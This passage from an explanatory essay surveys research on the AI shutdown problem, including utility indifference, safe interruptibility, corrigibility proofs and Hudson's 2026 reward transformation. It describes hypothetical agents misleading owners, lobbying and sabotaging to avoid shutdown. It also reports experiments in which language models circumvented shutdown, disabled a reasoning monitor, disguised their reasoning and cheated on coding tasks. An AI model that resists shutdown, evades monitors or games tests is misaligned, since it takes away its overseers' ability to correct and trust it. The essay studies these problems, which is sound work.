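The readers' formula makes the agent refuse the stranger's deal, because it evaluates $U_N$ on the observation that actually occurred. When the button is pressed, the stranger owes nothing, so accepting scores −1. But this formula also fails if the promise changes slightly. Suppose the stranger promises 2 units if the agent keeps working after somebody presses the button. The best attainable value of $U_N$ is then −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent accepts. It then shuts down as intended when the button is pressed, so it never receives the 2 units.

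Owners who are prepared to act on their own cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the owners would cut the power half the time if the greenhouse AI ignored the button. After a press, the AI could then expect at most 5 tonnes from carrying on, instead of 10. With shutdown worth 3, leaving the owners alone scores 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 8 = 10.5. The misleading report, which lowers output by a tonne and the chance of a press to 0.1, scores 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 11.55, so the AI misleads them. The LessWrong critic who mentioned phoning the power station had made the same point about Armstrong's original filter.

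The *Forum digest* describes two alternatives that Armstrong suggested. One replaces Pearl's intervention with a random event like the one in Armstrong's filter. In the other, pressing the button lets the agent change its own utility function, and the agent gets a tiny bonus for doing so. The bonus gives the agent some reason to get the button pressed, but only if it would lose almost no utility in the process.

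Soares was "fairly pleased" with the October formula before he conceded the blackmail point. In 2025, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprinted his and Yudkowsky's verdict that nobody had come up with a really good idea. The reader who invented Bob found this verdict puzzling, since the rule seemed to solve the narrow problem of switching goals. The reader was right that Bob has no incentive to touch the button, but MIRI also wanted an agent that would preserve its ability to switch.

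### The price of staying correctable

The designers still have to decide how much $U_S$ should count against $U_N$. The second reader worried that the decisions with the most at stake under $U_N$ would also be the most dangerous. An AI might decide that it had to take over the world to save it, and start building an army of subagents. If making them correctable added to the risk of failure, the AI might judge that correctability wasn't worth the added risk.

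Suppose that leaving the stop code out of the army gains 5,000 units of $U_N$ and loses 1,000 of $U_S$, so the AI leaves it out. If the designers multiply $U_S$ by ten, the loss becomes 10,000 and the AI puts the code in. But the same AI may then be useless on a building site. Suppose a safety check there would remove a 2% chance that the machines fail to stop, but would use up all the time available for a building worth 100. With the original $U_S$, the check is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the AI skips it and builds. With the multiplied $U_S$, the check is worth 200, so the AI does the check and never builds anything.

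The reader thought a well-designed $U_S$ could handle this by penalising large failures more than small ones. Soares agreed with the concern and said it was really hard to specify $U_S$ and to make it work well with $U_N$.

He also saw a weakness in how each correction relies on a particular agent's expectations, which may be wrong. If that agent built a second agent to maximise the same function, which would still contain the first agent's expectations, the second would probably have an incentive to look for and exploit any mistakes in them.

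### Taylor and Olah's stable plans

A later proposal tried to keep the real probability of a press while removing the agent's reason to change it. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, had the idea, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI helped to formalise it. In the version for plans with several steps, Taylor and Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, score an alternative plan $\pi'$ against the agent's actual plan $\pi$ as

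$$v_\pi(\pi') = \sum_b P(B = b \mid \pi)\; E[U(C) \mid do(b), \pi'],$$

where $B$ is the state of the button and $C$ is the outcome. The actual plan determines how likely a press is. The agent then holds that probability fixed and asks whether any other plan would do better. If none would, the plan is stable and the agent may follow it.

This agent no longer has a reason to accept the stranger's deal. If the owners are certain to press the button, the agent gives zero weight to the case where they don't, and so to anything the stranger promises to pay in that case.

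An example on Arbital shows why the rule must intervene on the button instead of conditioning on it. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the AI starts by assuming a 10% chance that the button is pressed. If the AI plans to press the button only when the asteroid hits, a hit appears to become only 10% likely. But that plan leads to a press 99% of the time. Once the AI assumes 99%, it does better by planning to press only if the asteroid misses. That leads to a press 1% of the time, so the AI changes its plan again. Taylor and Olah's intervention cuts the link between the asteroid and the button, so the AI sees no benefit in making the press depend on the asteroid. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that their basic version has a stable choice if the agent can pick among its actions at random.

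A stable choice can still be bad. In one of Taylor and Olah's examples, an AI plays a game with ten steps. At each step, it can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy the button. A person presses the button once the AI has made eight paperclips. The AI scores one point per paperclip if the button is never pressed, and one point per step spent shut down if it is. An ordinary maximiser takes control of the button. It can score 9 either by destroying the button and making nine paperclips or by pressing it and spending nine steps shut down.

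A commenter worked out what an agent following the new rule would do. If $p$ is the fixed chance of a press, making paperclips until somebody presses the button scores 10(1 − p) + 2p, while shutting down at once scores 10p. The two are equal when $p$ is 5/9. The agent therefore makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down at once, expecting about 5.6 points. In reality, making paperclips leads to a press and leaves only two steps for shutting down, which scores 2. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, which scores 0. The true average is about 1.1, so the agent does very badly by its own utility function, although it has left the button alone.

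The rule also makes the agent ignore warnings. Another commenter imagined a coin that the AI sees before it makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses the button if, and only if, the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if somebody presses the button, and a staple is worth 2 if nobody does. The sensible plan is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which averages 2.5. But the agent calculates as if the coin and the button were unrelated, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. For the same reason, an AI that saw its programmers getting ready to shut it down would not wind up its work early. One participant replied that the rule was meant to make the agent ignore the coin, since the coin matters only because it determines whether somebody presses the button.

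Arbital describes a suspected flaw that is more general: the agent may give the actual world a probability of zero or close to it. Suppose there is a fire on one day in a thousand, and the owners press the button on those days and no others. An agent that treats the fire and the press as independent puts the chance of both at one in a million, a thousand times too low. It would have little reason to prepare for shutting down during a fire, even though every shutdown will happen during one. Arbital says its contributors were still working out how such an agent would behave.

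Armstrong compared the proposal with a variant of his own in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016). In his variant, the agent calculates the probability of a button press from a separate, fixed distribution over actions instead of from its own plan. A commenter objected that this distribution might bear little relation to what the agent does. For example, if people never press the button when an AI acts at random, an AI that used random actions as its reference would be certain that nobody would press it, and wouldn't check. Letting the agent update the probability as it acts would help, but an early version of the agent might then rewrite itself to keep the old probability. Three years later, another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's variant also let the agent enter a lottery and press the button if it lost.

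## Later tests of indifference, 2016 to 2026

The agents in the earlier documents know how the world works and plan everything in advance. Many AI systems instead learn by trial and error, and these systems can learn to avoid their off switches without planning to. Armstrong studied this problem with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind.

### Interrupting an agent that learns

A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns which actions earn the most. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot learns that going outside often earns nothing, which gives it more reason to stay in and sort, although its owners care more about the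 boxes outside.

Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong's workshop paper with a first attempt at a remedy, the compensatory reward. Their bibliography lists that paper under the title of the 2010 report. Their own remedy leaves the rewards unchanged. When someone presses the button, a separate "interruption policy" temporarily chooses the agent's actions, so the learning algorithm treats those actions as the agent's own. Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on the algorithm.

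Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ones. Both keep an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, $r$, and the value of the next situation, $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

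where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning asks what the best next action would be worth, and Sarsa asks what the real one was worth.

In a small example from the paper, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to a second place and earn 1 at every step. There, people interrupt it at least half the time and make it take an action that earns nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving 2.

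Suppose the agent moves, earns 1, and somebody interrupts it at once. Q-learning uses the best action available in the second place, which is worth 2, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as if nobody had interfered. Sarsa uses the forced action, which is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its target is at most 1.5. If people interrupt half the time, Sarsa's estimate for moving averages no more than 1.75. This is below the 1.8 for staying, so the agent learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it.

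The repair to Sarsa is small. After an interruption, the altered version ignores the forced action and updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it ends up with the same estimates as an agent that nobody interrupts. In effect, the interrupted agent gets the value it would have had without the interruption, as it would under Armstrong's filter.

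Their proofs require the button to fail occasionally. If people always interrupted an agent in the same situation, it could never explore that situation, so the chance that a press takes effect must start below one and rise towards it. They prove that a chance of $1 - c/\log t$ after $t$ steps is sufficient, with $c$ no greater than 1. With $c = 1$, the agent would still ignore about one press in fourteen after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

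### What the learning version leaves out

Orseau and Armstrong also offer a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. They consider an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, with two minor changes to the agent's algorithm, people can interrupt it repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

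This is narrower than it sounds, because in their model the interruption is part of the agent, not part of the environment it learns about, and the agent has no actions that rewrite its code or build a successor. Hudson similarly objects that the method works only if the agent's picture of the world contains neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signal.

Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility* (2017), called *Safely Interruptible Agents* groundbreaking and traced it to utility indifference, but said that some press coverage had misread it as solving the general problem. The method only changes what an agent learns after a real interruption. An AI that foresaw its first shutdown could act before it had any interruption to learn from. An AI that could inspect its own code would also have no reason to keep the interruptibility code. *Corrigibility* raised the same objection about successors, but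 it is hard to express in the setting that *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses.

Orseau and Armstrong list scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night at 2 am, among their open questions. People would want the agent to tidy up its work beforehand, but an agent that has learned to act as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. The two researchers thought this might need a completely different solution.

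MIRI's notice *New paper: Safely interruptible agents* (2016) described the paper as work on error-tolerant agents, the part of MIRI's programme that included corrigibility, and listed Armstrong as a research associate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents learning at once. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small grid test with a 50% chance of an interruption, which Hudson later adapted. In this test, the interruption holds the agent in place instead of overriding its actions, and an agent that uses the button gets the highest reward. Q-learning's immunity to interruptions therefore depends on how people carry them out.

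### Three aims under one name

By 2017, "indifference" covered several methods, which Armstrong and O'Rourke sorted by purpose. Their example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it believes are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar and gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's looks correctly indicate whether they are an adult two times in three. People check the identity cards of 1% of visitors, and the robot loses 1 if they catch a mistake. It also loses 1 whenever it asks for a card itself. The robot earns about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

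The first aim is to let a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. The designers could reward drinks according to whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every card, which the robot can't change by handing out wristbands. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this doesn't suit designers who want people to have real control, since pressing a real button wouldn't affect a reward that depended on an imaginary one. Their alternative counts only the rare cases where a person has checked the card, and the robot can't arrange those checks.

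"Effective disbelief" makes the agent act as though an event will never happen. The robot would hand out wristbands honestly if it acted as though somebody will check every visitor. Armstrong's 2010 filter is an example of effective disbelief. The remaining aim is a "seamless transition", in which an agent pursues one reward and then another without preparing for the change, as in his 2015 workshop paper.

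For the transition, they use a correction of the familiar form. If the reward changes from $R$ to $R'$, the agent receives $V(R) - V(R')$, where each $V$ is the total it can expect under that reward from then on. They then admit that this correction "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. Their suggestion is to subtract slightly less:

$$C = V(R) - (1-\varepsilon)\,V(R').$$

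The agent's expected total after the change is then $V(R) + \varepsilon V(R')$. This includes a small fraction of the new goal's value, so the agent has a slight reason to protect it.

In the construction project, skipping the stop code gains the agent 0.01 and makes a shutdown worth −1,000 instead of 0. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the agent now loses 1 unit whenever somebody presses the button and the machines keep running. It therefore writes the code if it thinks the chance of a press is above 1%. But it is no longer quite indifferent to the button. If the designers had valued a clean shutdown at 50, a press would add 0.05, and the agent would give up almost that much to cause one.

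This may be the "small tweak" that Armstrong mentioned in 2015, although the 2017 paper doesn't say so. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe it in two sentences, without proof, and say only that the agent would "likely" still behave as intended.

### Holtman's penalty for losing the means to obey

Holtman made a more determined attempt to repair the fault. In the simulated car factory, the agent receives a correction when the public presses the button:

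$$f(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $x$ is the actual state of the world at that moment, $V_N(x)$ is what an agent with the old goal could still earn from there, and $V_S(x)$ is what an agent with the new goal could. The correction has the same form as Karl's rule from October 2014, so the agent has no reason to manage the news. In simulations of the correction, the agent stopped lobbying the public, no matter how effective lobbying would have been.

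The agent also neglected its equipment, as Theorem 6 predicts. In one run, electric-car production will fail at step 10 unless the agent gives up one petrol car at step 3 to prevent it. The agent builds the petrol car. The public presses the button after step 6, and the agent makes electric cars for three steps until production fails, then sits idle for the rest of the run.

Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 at any step from which an agent with the new goal could not earn at least 5. The penalty is part of the old goal, so it applies before anyone presses the button and again in the imagined future behind $V_N(x)$. It doesn't cancel or depend on when the public presses the button. With the penalty, the agent gives up the petrol car. It also builds a second assembly line that obeys a stop signal, whereas the agent without the penalty is indifferent between that line and an equally expensive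 one that ignores the signal.

Soares and colleagues had warned that penalties leave gaps, and Holtman found one. The new goal counts finished petrol cars, so a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines doesn't lower the score, and the main agent has no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer sub-agents they can redirect, since their own plans may change, but he doesn't prove this.

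He also tried reducing the whole correction by a tenth, which resembles the use of $\varepsilon$. The agent with this smaller correction also built the stoppable line, but it lobbied twice for a later press.

### A goal inside the world

Holtman argues that the 2015 result comes partly from the model behind it. Soares and colleagues treat the utility function as outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else can change it, and finds that the agent does protect it.

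An example with invented figures and no discounting shows why. An agent with the new goal could earn 100 after a press by building electric cars. If it had tampered with its future goal so that it kept building petrol cars, it would earn −200 instead. The correction would still subtract 100, because $V_S(x)$ describes an agent whose goal is intact. Tampering would therefore lose the agent 300, so it leaves its goal alone.

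If the goal is intact but the factory can no longer make electric cars, the agent earns 0 after a press and $V_S(x)$ is also 0, so the agent loses nothing. This correction protects the agent's motive to shut down but not its ability to do so. Holtman's criticism therefore weakens the 2015 paper's argument about an agent deleting its own shutdown code, but his simulations support the paper's argument about machinery.

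In one of Holtman's simulations, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it takes about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. Holtman concludes that no design can be corrigible in every possible world, and that proofs have to assume something about what the world contains.

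Subtracting $V_S(x)$ causes another problem, which Holtman discovered when he couldn't finish a proof without an extra assumption. The agent can build a device that detects any agent with only the new goal and sabotages its car production. The device never affects the real agent, which always has the combined goal, but it would sabotage the imaginary agent used to calculate $V_S(x)$, which has only the new goal. This lowers $V_S(x)$, so less is subtracted and the agent gains from every button press. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and prevents it by redefining the imaginary agent so that no device could tell it from the real one.

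He claims that the finished design meets all five of the 2015 requirements, plus a sixth about maintaining the shutdown equipment. This claim relies on his forecast about sub-agents. He also reports finding, in later work, a case in which an agent provably meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like.

### What indifference guarantees

Carey and Everitt compared indifference with competing proposals in a single framework. Their example is a chatbot whose goal is to keep its user talking. It can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and if the user does ask, it can open a new window and continue. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties.

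- It shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It leaves the person "vigilant", meaning that they ask whenever letting it continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
- Shutting it down at any point does no harm overall, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

They prove that any such agent benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average.

Earlier proofs had shown that indifference removes an agent's incentive to control the instruction it receives. Carey and Everitt identify what else a designer would have to assume to conclude that the agent is instructable. The person must remain vigilant while the agent pursues only its normal task. The agent must still be able to obey after doing whatever suits that task best. Every instruction must have some chance of being given, and shutting down must never be harmful.

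The guarantee assumes that the agent can still obey, but according to Theorem 6, indifference does not ensure this. If the construction agent has already built machines that ignore the button, the guarantee doesn't apply. Even when all four assumptions hold, it covers only situations that can arise under the agent's plan.

Carey had reached a similar conclusion from his games in 2017. He interprets the route around the button as representing an agent that turns itself into one without a button. To close that route, he suggested that the reward for shutting down should match what the agent could have received by avoiding shutdown altogether, rather than what it would receive from the button onwards.

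Carey and Everitt's framework favours what they call causal indifference, which they credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The agent maximises

$$E[R^N \mid do(\text{carry on})] + E[R^S \mid do(\text{shut down})],$$

where $R^N$ and $R^S$ are the rewards for normal work and for shutting down. This closely resembles the formula that Soares posted in October 2014. The agent prepares for both instructions and can't gain by changing their probabilities. The designers now need to assume only that some obedient plan exists, not that the agent's favourite plan for normal work happens to be one.

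Neither version gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. An AI that gains nothing by hiding a fault may also gain nothing by mentioning it, and people who don't know about the fault won't press the button. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that imposes all three properties directly, but it requires information about what people value. They concede that designers who had that information could simply build an AI to maximise what people value.

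### Thornley's theorem

The 2014 paper's first two theorems are about agents with a particular kind of utility function. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how much of the problem remains under weaker assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first of Thornley's theorems. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely to be pressed, or make it more likely to be pressed. Thornley assumes the following about the agent's preferences.

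- They don't depend on which other options are available.
- They are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A higher chance of a better outcome is better.
- Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference.
- The agent plans backwards, predicting what it will do later and choosing accordingly.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

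Under these conditions, an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

The greenhouse example shows how this extends the earlier result. If a normal day is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 9, cutting the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the average from 9.5 to 9.9. In the 2014 version, a reward of 9 was safe because misleading the owners lost the AI a tonne of tomatoes. If tampering loses the AI nothing, even a slight preference gives it a reason to tamper. Thornley's argument also doesn't require assigning numbers to the agent's values or analysing a correction term.

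The theorem still allows the agent to be exactly indifferent between the two prospects, which a correction term tries to arrange, or to lack a preference between them without being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds £10 to the salary, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music may still be unable to when one of them pays £10 more.

Thornley's later proposal takes this second route. Its agents have preferences only between futures of the same length. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of roughly this kind in 2026 to collect coins on a grid. The reward encourages an agent to choose at random how long the game will last, then collect as many coins as it can in that time. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both random choice and coin collection.

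Thorstad objects that this can make an agent pass up large gains. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which is enough time to collect another coin. The trained agent presses the button only about half the time, and would do the same if the extra time were worth a thousand coins. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain, so it isn't fully corrigible. The problem Thorstad describes looks hard to avoid, though, because an agent that always took steps to stay on when there was more to gain would be acting like the chess robot that fits a lock.

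Thorstad also objects to the assumption that agents don't mind tampering. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found but drops it when told to. An AI that cared what people wanted might likewise prefer to carry on until somebody asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that carrying on was dangerous. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an AI to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe.

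This is the hope behind the off-switch game, and Carey's example of a sign error is still a good objection to it. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the shutdown problem could argue this way, but he objects that they still need to argue that AI would be so badly mistaken or so unconcerned, since the theorem doesn't show it.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson presented the most recent design at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It starts by giving the agent a reliable way to refuse any update to its goals, including a shutdown, without sacrificing anything. Most safety researchers would hesitate to provide this, but it means the agent has no reason to make sacrifices for another way of preventing updates. The design then works only if the agent can be made not to use the refusal option it has.

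Hudson replaces the agent's original reward with a prediction. For each action, the agent receives the long-term value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. It receives this whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus, $\delta$, if it accepts:

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if the agent accepts updates,}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses.}\end{cases}$$

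Suppose that in Hudson's grid, reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button that disables shutdown requests subtracts 1, and the tile on the way triggers a shutdown request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the options score as follows.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refusing requests | **10** | 10 |
| Goes straight there, accepting requests | 5 | **10.1** |
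| Presses the button first, refusing requests | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first, accepting requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and lets people shut it down on the way.

Hudson also makes the agent short-sighted. It maximises only the reward for its current action, which it receives as soon as it chooses the action, before anything happens. All the long-term planning is inside the prediction. The agent can't raise its reward by preserving its current goal or tampering with the calculation, since either would take effect only after it had received the reward.

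Hudson proves that this works for nearly any starting goal and does not reduce performance before the first update request. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standards. In the grid tests, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while standard training almost never produced that behaviour. In a second test, with an agent picking fruit, giving the agent a large reward for each update did about as well overall as the transformation.

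Whether this descends from utility indifference depends partly on how the term is defined. Hudson takes the problem from the Corrigibility paper and discusses Orseau and Armstrong, but cites neither Armstrong's 2010 report nor his workshop paper. Still, the central step is the same as in 2010. Armstrong set the value of worlds where the signal gets through equal to that of worlds where the wire blocks it, and Hudson sets the value of accepting an update equal to that of refusing it. Hudson also describes the version without the bonus as indifferent to refusing. Hudson's counterpart to the blocked signal is refusing the update, which the agent can always do, so the method doesn't need a quantum device.

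The new design shares some of the old limitations. It does not rule out an action that prevents updates without reducing the agent's reward, so Hudson advises making any disruption of the update channel reduce that reward at least slightly. The reward also ignores what happens after an update, so the agent has no reason to prepare for one, and the construction agent would still skip the stop code for a gain of 0.01.

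Hudson penalizes every action that creates a successor without the same property, and makes the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. The agent may also refuse updates on behalf of the agents it builds, so it has less reason to want them uncorrectable. But the proof assumes that the designers already have a list of the forbidden actions. Hudson suggests that the list could start with training a neural network on an uncorrectable goal, and leaves a full definition to others.

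### Do these results apply to trained models?

Holtman's simulations bear on the 2025 dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares, who called the problem unsolved, and the LessWrong reader who invented Bob. In the simulations, an agent with essentially that reader's rule didn't lobby over the button and changed its goal when told to, but it also let its equipment fail in order to save one car. The evidence supports the reader on the narrow claim about swapping goals.

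People train today's AI models instead of writing utility functions for them, and Thorstad points to philosophers who question whether such systems are well described as maximising goals. If they aren't, proofs about what follows from a utility function may have little relevance to them, whichever side they support.

Thorstad reviews some direct evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three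 leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply.

A polite request would not have swayed a planner with a fixed goal of solving maths problems, but it mostly swayed these models, which suggests that the simplest version of the theory doesn't describe them. However, a model whose real aim was to follow instructions would behave in the same way, and the experiment didn't test whether it would accept a change to that aim. Researchers are still building tests of this kind. *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to turn any run of an AI agent into one, and cites the Corrigibility paper.

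Hudson argues that the transformation should help even if a trained model isn't maximising anything. During training, accepting an update would always earn more reward than refusing it, and giving something up to avoid one would never earn extra, so training should strengthen the habit of accepting updates without trying to avoid them.

Hudson has so far tested the transformed goal on language models only by describing it in their instructions. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a second model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When the models could switch this monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal to them instead, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to cheat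 on 92% of the tasks, and the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.
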